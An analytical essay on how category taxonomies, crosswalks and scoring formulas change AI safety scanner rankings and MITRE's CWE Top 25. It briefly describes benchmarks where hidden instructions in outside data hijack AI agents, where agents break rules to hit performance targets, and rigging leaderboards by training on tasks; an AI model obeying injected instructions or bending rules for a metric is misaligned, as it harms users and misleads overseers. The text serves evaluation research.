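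The mean win rate does have the practical advantage of being harder to game than the plain mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task puts the model first on it. For the median model on a leaderboard with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, the number was 22 under the mean win rate, 13 under the mean, and 12 under both the median and majority voting. Majority voting was easier to game than the mean win rate even though both use only rankings. Large gains on a few tasks can raise a mean a lot, but they add only a limited number of wins.

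Score-based benchmarks are also unstable. Zhang and Hardt measured this by supposing that some of a task's answer labels were random, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. This is equivalent to giving the task less weight. In the seven benchmarks they examined, they could move at least one model by 18% to 71% of the length of the ranking while keeping at least a tenth of each task's labels intact. They used an algorithm to search for the most disruptive combination, so these figures are close to worst cases.

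The benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models most differently were also the easiest to disrupt, with a correlation of 0.96 between disagreement and sensitivity. This fits the dominance result, since weights matter only where probes give different rankings. A safety scanner that tests very different kinds of failure is likely to produce conflicting rankings. Those conflicts are useful to someone choosing a model, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on the choice of formula.

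## Comparing results reported under different taxonomies

The comparisons so far have used the same tests for every model. Often, though, two companies use different tools, or one company changes tools between scans of the same model. Comparing the results then requires a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another.

Even an accurate crosswalk may not be enough to make results comparable. In the constructed example, suppose one company scans Model A and reports jailbreaks (P1 and P2) and prompt injection (P3) as separate categories. Another company runs the same prompts on Model B but reports all three probes as one category, "prompt attacks". Each category score is the unweighted mean of its probes' scores. Model A's report lists 10% for jailbreaks and 40% for injection, while Model B's lists 23.3% for prompt attacks. The crosswalk is simple and correct,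 since jailbreaks and injection together make up prompt attacks.

| Constructed data: failure rate on prompt attacks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Model A's two published scores, against Model B's published score | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Every probe counts equally for both models | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Every prompt counts equally for both models | 14.3% | 27.1% |

Model A is safer than Model B when both are scored by B's method. A's jailbreak category has two probes and its injection category has one, so its score is (10 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 20%. An analyst who averages A's two category scores instead will wrongly conclude that B is safer. To compare the models correctly, the analyst needs the number of probes in each category as well as the crosswalk.

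Going from a broad category to a narrow one is harder. Suppose a category has a failure rate of $m$, and one part of it carries a share $\alpha$ of its weight. The failure rate $f$ of that part can be anywhere in the range

$$\max\left(0,\frac{m-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)\le f\le \min\left(1,\frac{m}{\alpha}\right)$$

Injection has a third of the weight in prompt attacks, so Model B's 23.3% is consistent with any injection failure rate from 0% to 70%. The true rate is 10%, but readers can't tell from the report whether B handles injection better or worse than A.

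### Building a crosswalk

To build a crosswalk, someone chooses a target taxonomy, defines its categories and decides where each source category belongs. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, did this for safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The datasets used at least ten schemes that were not equivalent, from a simple split between offensive and inoffensive text to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. Onuoha and colleagues mapped them all to six categories of harm under stated rules:

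- match a label only if its definition in the source paper fits the target category, whatever its name;
- if a label covers two target categories, record it under both and flag the split;
- if it fits none of them, leave it out of the framework;
- keep the original label, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the mapping.

Categories can differ by definition from what their names suggest. One dataset grades hostile speech as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. By definition, these grades belong under harassment, hate speech and extremism respectively, although their names look like a single scale of severity. The last rule also lets others check such decisions.

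Recording a label under two categories works well for listing what datasets cover. If someone used the same crosswalk to convert scores, the tests with that label would count twice, like the constructed probes with several labels.

The designer must also choose whether to map whole categories or individual prompts. *DANGERLENS* (2026) maps the categories of several benchmarks to eight kinds of harm, according to how the harm happens or whom it affects. Each prompt inherits its category's mapping instead of getting a new label. This saves work and keeps the mapping consistent, but a prompt that doesn't fit its original category well may end up under the wrong kind of harm. *DANGERLENS* compares two conditions using the same prompts and labels, so any misplaced prompt is misplaced in both. Two reports based on different prompts may have different misplaced prompts, which can distort a comparison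 between them.

### Matches that are only approximate

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compared the benchmark's taxonomy with 17 others. It found a match for every category in four of the other taxonomies, and for all but one in seven more. That suggests broad agreement about what counts as harm, but many of the matches were loose.

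Vidgen and colleagues matched the "illegal activities" category of the SafetyBench benchmark to five MLCommons categories: child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes. A model's failure rate for illegal activities therefore doesn't show its failure rate for any one of the five. In HarmBench, the closest match for suicide and self-harm was "general harm", a small category that mixes subjects. For one commercial content filter, they matched "graphic violence" to weapons of mass destruction, although a description of a stabbing has little in common with instructions for a chemical weapon.

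Different taxonomies called hate speech "hateful content", "derogatory" or "identity attacks", so a search for identical names would have missed real matches. The same name could also cover different content, as "sexual content" usually meant pornography but sometimes included sex crimes. Nearly all of the taxonomies also had categories that MLCommons lacked, such as misinformation and profanity. Vidgen and colleagues noted that broad categories make results hard to interpret. They used their table to compare coverage, for which a loose match can be good enough, but converting scores requires much closer matches.

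Careful researchers can also map the same subject differently. Vidgen and colleagues matched HarmBench's cybercrime category to non-violent crimes. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) maps the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to MLCommons' later AILuminate hazards. It matches "cyber offence" to intellectual property and privacy violations, and puts non-violent crimes under "harmful manipulation". Someone who relied on this second mapping would judge a model's cyber risk from its answers about copyright and personal data.

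Merging categories loses information even when everyone agrees on the mapping. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes small filters trained to sort unsafe prompts into seven categories based on AILuminate's twelve hazards. The researchers combined violent crimes and weapons into "physical harm", partly because there was too little public training data on weapons. To test the filters on AILuminate, they expand each category back into its original hazards, which they call "a lossy but consistent transformation". A warning about physical harm then counts as a warning about both violent crimes and weapons, so nobody can tell which one the filter detected. The researchers decided that they could not score their filters directly against filters with other taxonomies, which was sensible because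 a poor mapping between taxonomies could easily have produced a difference larger than any real one.

A shared taxonomy would avoid much of this work. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, adopts MLCommons' categories for that reason, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions.

### Scanners with different coverage

A crosswalk can't fill in results for harms that one of the tools never tested. Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval) on the same four models. Of the five broad attack categories they used, jailbreaks was the only one that all four scanners covered. The next table pools their published failure rates over all the prompts in each scanner. "Context" is short for context and continuation attacks, which mostly try to draw out social biases.

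| Scanner | Prompts | Largest category | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | Context (72%) | 23.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | Code generation (75%) | 26.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| PyRIT | 330 | Jailbreaks (94%) | 11.2% | 7.1% | 29.4% | 9.4% |
| Giskard | 190 | Context (53%) | 17.4% | 15.3% | 16.8% | 47.9% |

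GPT-4o ranks as the safest model and Command R as the least safe under garak, but their positions are reversed under CyberSecEval. If a company had scanned Command R with garak one year and CyberSecEval the next, the model's measured failure rate would have fallen from 37% to 20% without any change to the model.

Similar totals can be just as misleading. LLaMA's 26.4% in garak comes mainly from prompts about bias, while GPT-4o's 26.7% in CyberSecEval comes mainly from prompts that ask for code.

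Comparing only matching categories sometimes brings results into agreement. On jailbreaks alone, LLaMA is the safest model and Command R the least safe in both garak and CyberSecEval. The reversal of the top and bottom models in their overall rankings therefore comes from their other tests. LLaMA is also the safest on jailbreaks in PyRIT, and in Giskard it is second, behind the safest model by about two prompts out of 90.

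Code generation is the other category that garak and CyberSecEval share, but their results for it disagree. Command R has a failure rate of 74% in garak, the second highest of the four models, and 10% in CyberSecEval, the lowest. In garak, the category consists of requests for malware. CyberSecEval also checks whether a model writes insecure code when a programmer asks for ordinary help. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write insecure code, so there is no reason to expect the two rates to agree. The scanners' detectors also differ and make many mistakes, which probably explains part of the gap.

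If two models have been tested with different scanners, an analyst could compare each with a third model tested with both. This works only if the two scanners would find roughly the same gaps between models, and the analyst doesn't know whether they would. Suppose that only garak results were available for GPT-4o and only CyberSecEval results for Command R, with LLaMA tested on both. GPT-4o is 2.6 percentage points safer than LLaMA in garak, and Command R is about one point safer than LLaMA in CyberSecEval, so the analyst would conclude that GPT-4o is slightly safer than Command R. But when both models are tested with the same scanner, GPT-4o is ahead by 13 points in garak and Command R is ahead by more than 6 in CyberSecEval.

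These figures are for the 2024 versions, but coverage still varies between scanners. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) singles out garak for covering dozens of categories, including bias, false statements and prompt injection.

Two studies can also use the same scanner and test different things. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) ran 35 garak probes on six models and grouped them into its own seven categories, chosen for the risks of AI agents. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used 11 of the 33 categories garak then had. It left out jailbreaks because the method it was comparing with garak doesn't analyse them. Both studies could report an overall "garak failure rate", but the two rates would measure mostly different things.

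### Whether a category measures the same thing in two benchmarks

Two categories that should match according to their definitions may still produce different test results. Researchers who design psychological tests call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, if two benchmarks both measure how well models protect privacy, they should rank the models in a similar order.

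In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) checked this for five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so their categories should be easier to match than most. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold.

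They tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to remove refusals, and six were popular variants that others had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, only five of which were the original benchmarks.

The scorers differed widely in what they counted as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions' scorer marked 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate somewhat more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat that difference as suggestive because the sample was small.

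They then ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between the models. Those at the extremes mostly changed rank little. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model trained for finance moved nine places depending on the combination, and two others moved six.

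To compare categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. It relies on rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Let $r_{b,h}$ be the ranking of the models by benchmark $b$ on harm category $h$. The method compares two averages:

$$C_h=\operatorname{mean}_{\,b\ne b'}\ \rho(r_{b,h},\,r_{b',h}),\qquad D_h=\operatorname{mean}_{\,b,\;h'\ne h}\ \rho(r_{b,h},\,r_{b,h'})$$

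The convergent correlation $C_h$ measures how well different benchmarks agree on the same category. The discriminant correlation $D_h$ measures how closely a category's ranking matches the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark. If $C_h$ is higher, the category's name predicts the ranking better than the choice of benchmark does. If $D_h$ is higher, the ranking depends more on the benchmark than on the kind of harm.

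| Category | Convergent | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

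Fraud has the best result, but its lead is only 0.029. With 13 models, a single rank correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95. Averaging several correlations reduces this uncertainty only a little because they all come from the same 13 models. The table is therefore weak evidence that fraud meets the criterion and that malware, which falls short by 0.027, does not.

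Fraud's two high correlations are more informative. The benchmarks rank the models in much the same order on fraud, and each benchmark's fraud ranking is close to its rankings on other categories. This could mostly reflect how willing each model is to answer harmful requests in general. The models with their refusals removed probably raise both correlations, since almost any harmful prompt would separate them from the rest. Agreement on fraud could be much lower among well-protected commercial models.

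For privacy, by contrast, the convergent correlation is 0.395 below the discriminant correlation, and two other categories have gaps almost as large. A model's privacy ranking in one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of its ranking in another.

The rankings may disagree for at least two reasons. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels only, so "privacy" may cover different requests in different benchmarks. Onuoha and colleagues' first rule is meant to prevent this. The scorers may also disagree about the same answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the prompts with the most disagreement included questions about how surveillance can reveal private information. Some scorers objected to any substantial explanation, while others objected only to usable instructions. Applying a single scorer to every benchmark's privacy prompts would help separate the two causes.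 If the rankings still disagreed, the prompts would be the more likely reason.

Failure rates from different benchmarks aren't interchangeable, even when the benchmarks' rankings match closely. Two benchmarks could rank models identically on fraud while one reports failure rates five times as high as the other. If Model A failed 20% of the time on one and Model B failed 30% of the time on the other, readers still couldn't tell which model fails more often.

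### What low agreement can mean

Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf, seem to agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks;
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether instructions hidden in outside data can hijack it;
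- ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target.

Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, at 74%, and the best on AgentDojo, at 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

Li, Fung and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models without ties,

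$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. They found $W=0.10$ with a p-value of 0.94, based on the 11 models with complete results. Unrelated rankings would therefore agree at least this much 94% of the time.

Random rankings produce an average $W$ of $1/m$, or 0.25 for four rankings, so 0.10 is lower than expected by chance. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of $(4\times0.10-1)/3=-0.2$. Recalculating $W$ from the rounded scores in their table, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still below 0.25.

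Li, Fung and colleagues find that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. They also say the result is consistent with benchmarks that measure independent risks, in which case there is no contradiction. An agent can refuse harmful requests from its user, which AgentHarm tests, and still obey instructions hidden in an email, which AgentDojo tests. If the risks are independent, the two benchmarks should rank models differently, and a company should look at the benchmark for the risk it faces.

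Unreliable measurement could also produce low agreement. In the standard theory of test scores, random error shrinks the correlation between two tests:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.52. The observed correlation approaches zero as either reliability approaches zero.

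Comparing two tests of the same risk would help tell these explanations apart. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only such pair in the study, but InjecAgent hardly distinguishes between the models. Ten of the 11 ranked models had no failures in 50 cases, and the other had one. This pair therefore can't show whether two injection benchmarks agree. AgentHarm has a milder version of this problem, because its five safest models differ by only one task out of 50.

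AgentDojo looks more reliable. The models ranked similarly in four of the simulated settings where it tests agents, including banking and travel, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.92, so random error is unlikely to explain why its results differ from those of the other benchmarks.

A consistent mistake could still explain it, however, and there is some reason to suspect one. Li, Fung and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus its "security" score. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to a widely available version of the benchmark, defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then contradicts this by equating security with the attack success rate. If the software's security score actually counts successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking is reversed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear to have failed every time,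 would then have resisted every attack. This is plausible because Inspect Evals lists an attack success rate of only 8.5% for the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Li, Fung and colleagues regard the 100% failure rates as real and attribute them to capable agents following every instruction they see.

Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises the recalculated $W$ from 0.19 to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the benchmarks would agree more than chance predicts. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 ranked models on all four benchmarks. The record of a single AgentDojo attack would show whether a success counts as 1 or 0, and therefore whether the scores should be reversed.

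## What happened to the CWE Top 25 when its classification changed

Since 2019, MITRE has used vulnerability records to calculate the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness. In 2025 it kept the formula but stopped merging detailed categories into broader ones before counting. The change is close to a natural experiment in how classification affects a ranking, though not a clean one, because the vulnerability records and the people labelling them also changed.

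### The levels of CWE and the simplified view

CWE contains more than 900 weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) lists four levels, from most abstract to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the lower three by how many of five details an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class usually specifies one or two of these, a base two or three, and a variant at least three.

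One branch of the hierarchy starts with the class CWE-119, which covers any operation outside the bounds of a memory buffer. The base CWE-787 is below it and covers writes outside those bounds. The variant CWE-122 is below CWE-787 and covers overflows in the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs.

Each CVE record can have one or more CWE labels, which MITRE calls mappings. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) normally choose labels from a simplified view of 130 weaknesses, called View-1003. According to its *2024 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2024), MITRE replaced each label outside this view with its closest ancestor inside it before calculating the ranking. It dropped labels that had no ancestor in the view. A vulnerability labelled CWE-122 therefore counted as CWE-787, but not also as CWE-119, a more distant ancestor.

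### A formula that adds up severity

Let $N_X$ be the number of records labelled with weakness $X$, and $\bar S_X$ their mean CVSS score. The Top 25 score is the normalised frequency times the normalised severity, times 100:

$$\text{Score}_X=100\times\frac{N_X-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\times\frac{\bar S_X-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

$N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest counts for any weakness, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest CVSS scores of any record. The most common weakness gets a frequency of 1, so its score depends only on its severity.

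If $N_{\min}$ is small enough to ignore, the formula simplifies. Multiplying a count by a mean gives a sum, so

$$\text{Score}_X\approx K\sum_{j\in X}(s_j-s_{\min})$$

where $K$ is the same for every weakness. Each record adds its severity, measured from the minimum, to every weakness on its list of labels. Merging two weaknesses therefore roughly adds their scores, apart from any records they share. In a model scan, by contrast, the failure rate of a merged category lies between the rates of its parts. Broad categories have a built-in advantage in the Top 25, and splitting one takes that advantage away.

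### The list without roll-up

Under the new rule, MITRE counted the labels on 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025 without converting them to the simplified view (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025). The number of classes in the Top 25 fell from nine to five, and six of the 25 entries were new. The ranks in the next table come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and its *2025 “On the Cusp”* list, which covers places 26 to 40.

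| Weakness | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined the Top 25** | | |
| CWE-120 Classic buffer overflow | None | 11 |
| CWE-121 Stack-based buffer overflow | None | 14 |
| CWE-122 Heap-based buffer overflow | None | 16 |
| CWE-284 Improper access control | None | 19 |
| CWE-639 Authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key | 30 | 24 |
| CWE-770 Allocation of resources without limits | 26 | 25 |
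| **Left the Top 25** | | |
| CWE-269 Improper privilege management | 15 | 29 |
| CWE-190 Integer overflow | 23 | 30 |
| CWE-287 Improper authentication | 14 | 31 |
| CWE-400 Uncontrolled resource consumption | 24 | 32 |
| CWE-798 Hard-coded credentials | 22 | 35 |
| CWE-119 Operations outside a memory buffer | 20 | 39 |

MITRE attributes the four missing ranks to the old method, and that explanation fits three of the entries. CWE-121 and CWE-122 are variants that used to count under a broader entry, and CWE-284 is a pillar, so it had no ancestor to move up to. CWE-120 is harder to explain because Galhardo and colleagues, using only entries from the simplified view, ranked it fifth among the more specific weaknesses of 2019. Unless MITRE later removed it from that view, roll-up alone cannot explain its missing rank.

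The clearest evidence concerns CWE-269, which covers mistakes in granting and managing a user's privileges. It had 219 records in 2025, but MITRE calculates that it would have had 633 if its children had still counted towards it. If the mean severity stays the same and the rarest weakness has one record, the score with roll-up is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{633-1}{219-1}\approx 2.9$$

The published scores, which the security company Agilicus reprinted in *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities* (2025), allow a rough estimate of how much the change in counting affected CWE-269's rank. CWE-284, the only pillar on the list, scored 4.07 with 508 records. If CWE-269 had the same mean severity, it would score about 1.7 with 219 records and 5.1 with 633. A score of 5.1 would put it 17th on the published list, so the change in counting could explain nearly all of its fall from 15th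 in 2024 to 29th.

This estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed severity. The 25th entry scored 2.54, so with 633 records, CWE-269 would have stayed on the list unless its severity, measured from the minimum, was less than half that of CWE-284. MITRE also thinks roll-up would probably have kept CWE-269 in the Top 25.

One of its children, CWE-266 (incorrect privilege assignment), finished 26th, three places above its parent. Privilege management as a whole was common enough to rank around 17th, but neither the parent nor the child made the Top 25. This resembles the election in which two versions of a popular candidate split the vote and both lose. The categories are the candidates here, so Tideman's clone condition applies directly, and the Top 25 doesn't meet it.

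Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) fell from second to fifth, with a score of 12.68. Stack-based and heap-based overflows, which are kinds of out-of-bounds write, scored 5.75 and 5.21. Combined, the three would score about 23.6 and rank third, behind SQL injection at 28.72 and well ahead of cross-site request forgery at 13.64. Records with more than one of the three labels would lower that total, but the combined category would not drop below third unless more than 90% of the stack and heap records also carried the CWE-787 label. Counting the overflows separately therefore accounts for about two of the three places that CWE-787 lost.

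### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

The figures 219 and 633 come from the same records and labels, so only the counting rule differs. The drop from nine classes to five is between two different years, and several other changes could have contributed to it.

The number of records grew by 23%, from 31,770 to 39,080. This growth could change the order because it was uneven across weaknesses. Records labelled as cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in other people's browsers, rose by more than 3,000. Since this is the most common weakness, its growth raised $N_{\max}$, which lowered every other weakness's score by the same factor and so did not change their order.

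The number of labels for weaknesses in the Top 25 rose 43%, from 19,797 in 2024 to 28,336 in 2025. This was faster than the growth in records, partly because the 2024 data had gaps. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) notes that many records from the first half of 2024 never received labels from NVD analysts, and that the count for out-of-bounds write fell by more than 2,000 that year. The organisations that publish CVE records, called CNAs, also labelled a larger share of the records, up from 53% in the 2024 dataset to 67% in the 2025 one. If CNAs choose labels differently from NVD analysts, ranks can change even when the underlying flaws don't.

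The labels also became more precise. MITRE marks some broad entries as "Discouraged" for labelling, and their share of Top 25 labels fell from 10.2% to 5.4%. The end of roll-up explains some of that fall, because rolled-up labels often landed on broad entries. But MITRE still found a decline after converting the 2025 labels to the simplified view as before, and says the best illustration is that CWE-119 and CWE-400 left the list. More precise labelling therefore probably explains at least part of the fall of those two. MITRE also excludes integer overflow, CWE-190, from the entries that may have dropped because they lost the records of their child entries, so the six departures do not all have the same cause.

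The 2024 list is also an awkward baseline, because MITRE changed how it reviewed labels that year. In earlier years, its own team relabelled many records that had vague or commonly misused labels. In 2024 it asked the CNAs to do this, and 7,183 of the 9,900 flagged records kept their existing labels without manual review. Only three weaknesses kept their 2023 rank. The 2025 review added suggestions from a language model, and CNAs checked 2,459 of 9,468 flagged records.

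The 2024 review probably also recorded fewer chains, in which one mistake leads to another, such as an integer overflow that causes an out-of-bounds write. The formula counts every weakness in a chain in full, so leaving out the first mistake lowers the count for that weakness even though the flaw is the same. MITRE thinks that fewer recorded chains may have been a major reason integer overflow and improper input validation moved down in 2024.

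### Parents listed beside their children

The 2025 team also found double counting. The CNA with the most records often gave a vulnerability both the correct specific label and its parent. Since the formula uses every label, each of these records added its full severity to both entries. MITRE says the extra parents influenced the dataset "considerably". The team removed this CNA's parent labels wherever a child was also present, which significantly reduced the number of abstract labels in the Top 25. The published correction covers only that CNA, so similar pairs from smaller CNAs may remain.

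Counting a record under its parent can be reasonable. Mell and Gueye (2020) argued in *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* that every record should count towards all its ancestors, since any flaw that fits a specific weakness also fits the more general one. NVD analysts normally recorded only the most specific label, so parents received too few records. Passing records up the hierarchy raised the average count per weakness from 88 to 295 in the 2019 data.

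This step also put more broad categories, called classes, in the ranking. Under the official formula, the top 25 included 8 classes without the step and 16 with it, although classes made up only 29% of the weaknesses in the simplified view. To address this, Mell and Gueye published two lists, one for classes and one for everything more specific, so that weaknesses are mostly ranked against others at a similar level of detail.

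This method would count every record once for the child and once for the parent, whichever labels its publisher listed, so the CNA's extra labels would not affect the counts. The 2025 counts were distorted because one large publisher listed parents and others didn't, so a parent's count partly reflected that publisher's labeling habits.

Mell and Gueye also measured how much their counting rule changed the ranking by frequency. Among the 36 classes, 213 of the 630 pairs (34%) swapped places, compared with 115 of 3,741 pairs (3%) among the 87 more specific weaknesses. Fewer of the specific weaknesses swapped because few of them have children from which to receive records.

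CWE has several official hierarchies, called views, designed for different users, and even an entry's list of parents depends on which view is used. The simplified view had 87 parent-child links, and Mell and Gueye raised the total to 135 by adding links from two other views. A record may therefore count towards a class under one view but not under another.

### Frequency against severity

The formula multiplies frequency by severity, but the resulting ranking mostly reflects frequency. Galhardo and colleagues, a team that included NIST researchers, tested it on 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019. The 20 highest-scoring weaknesses were the 20 most common, and they included only one of the ten most severe. For every possible list length, selecting by score instead of by frequency alone changed at most three entries. In every version they tried, scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with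 frequency and at most 0.25 with severity.

A weakness with ten times as many records as another will almost always rank above it, however mild its vulnerabilities are, because frequency varies proportionally more than severity. A few weaknesses have more than a thousand records and most have very few, so most normalised frequencies are close to zero. Normalised severities ranged only from 0.28 to 0.97, partly because the formula scales each weakness's mean score by the lowest and highest scores of individual records, which averages rarely reach.

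Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the count twice and scaling severity by the lowest and highest means:

$$\text{Score}'_X=100\times\frac{\ln\ln N_X}{\ln\ln N_{\max}}\times\frac{\bar S_X-\min\bar S}{\max\bar S-\min\bar S}$$

The frequency factor is zero for weaknesses with fewer than three records. In the 2019 data, cross-site scripting had 1,571 records and SQL injection had 384, so the original formula gives cross-site scripting about four times the frequency value of SQL injection. The new formula gives it only 12% more. SQL injection, with a mean severity of 8.89, came first among the more specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, with a mean severity of 5.83, dropped out of the top 20, although it had been second on MITRE's 2019 list.

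The double logarithm would also make a score less sensitive to roll-up. For CWE-269, an increase from 219 records to 633 would raise the frequency factor by about 11%, compared with 190% under the official formula. Ranks could still change, because the new scores are closer together.

Whether the correction improves the ranking depends on what the ranking is for. Multiplying the number of vulnerabilities by their mean severity gives their total severity, and a weakness with many more vulnerabilities can reasonably have a larger total. The double logarithm has no such simple interpretation. It makes the difference between 3 records and 30 count more than three times as much as the difference between 300 and 3,000. Galhardo and colleagues wanted a more even balance between the two factors, but they acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how to combine them.

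MITRE tried an experimental version of their formula and reported in *Supplemental Details* (2022) that the criticism also seemed to apply to that year's list. Cross-site scripting ranked second despite having the lowest mean severity in the Top 25, and several weaknesses fell more than ten places under the experimental version. MITRE still used the same multiplication in 2024 and 2025.

The same document lists other biases. The records leave out flaws that developers fix before release and flaws in online services or an organisation's private software. At least 2,507 records from 2020 and 2021 didn't contain enough information to identify the weakness. Researchers and their tools are better at finding some weaknesses than others, and a large publisher that writes mainly in C will add many mistakes typical of C.

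MITRE also notes that the formula ranks coding mistakes above design flaws. A web application may have dozens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities but only one weak login system, even if that flaw exposes everything. As an alternative, MITRE suggests measuring the share of products with at least one vulnerability of each kind. An application with dozens of similar flaws would then count once, much as a category average limits the influence of a probe with hundreds of similar prompts.

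### A ranking based on 182 records

MITRE also applies the 2025 method to a much smaller dataset, the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The US cybersecurity agency CISA catalogues these, and 182 of its entries fell within the period of the 2025 list. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), the 11th-ranked weakness had only four records, and below tenth place a difference of one record can change a weakness's rank. MITRE therefore published ten places instead of 25.

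The order is very different from the main list's. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), OS command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the underlying system, is first. Cross-site scripting is tenth instead of first, and missing authentication for a critical function is fourth instead of 21st. The formula and labelling rules are the same, so these differences come from the choice of records. Some of the differences may reflect what defenders can detect, since attacks that take place partly outside a company's network are harder to observe.

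Roll-up could affect even the top of this list. OS command injection has 20 exploited vulnerabilities and out-of-bounds write has 12, but heap-based overflow has another 6 and stack-based overflow 4. Under the old rule, out-of-bounds write would have up to 22 and would lead on frequency, though the final ranking would also depend on the mean severities. MITRE adds that some publishers may label heap overflows as out-of-bounds writes, so part of the gap between those two entries may come from how carefully people labelled them.

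### How far the comparison with model rankings goes

The Top 25's hierarchy, overlapping labels and formula each changed its ranking in ways that also occur in model scans. But a safety leaderboard ranks models and uses categories to determine how much each test counts, whereas the Top 25 ranks the categories themselves, which are kinds of weakness. The 2025 change therefore altered which categories were ranked as well as their scores.

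In a scan, the nearest equivalent to the Top 25 is a list of one model's most common failures. In the constructed example, persona jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage tie for first place on Model A's list with 40 failures each, followed by encoding jailbreaks with 20. If a report merges the two jailbreak probes, jailbreaks lead with 60 failures, even though Model A fails on only 10% of jailbreak prompts, its lowest rate on any kind of test. The Top 25 has no failure rates that could reveal such a mismatch.

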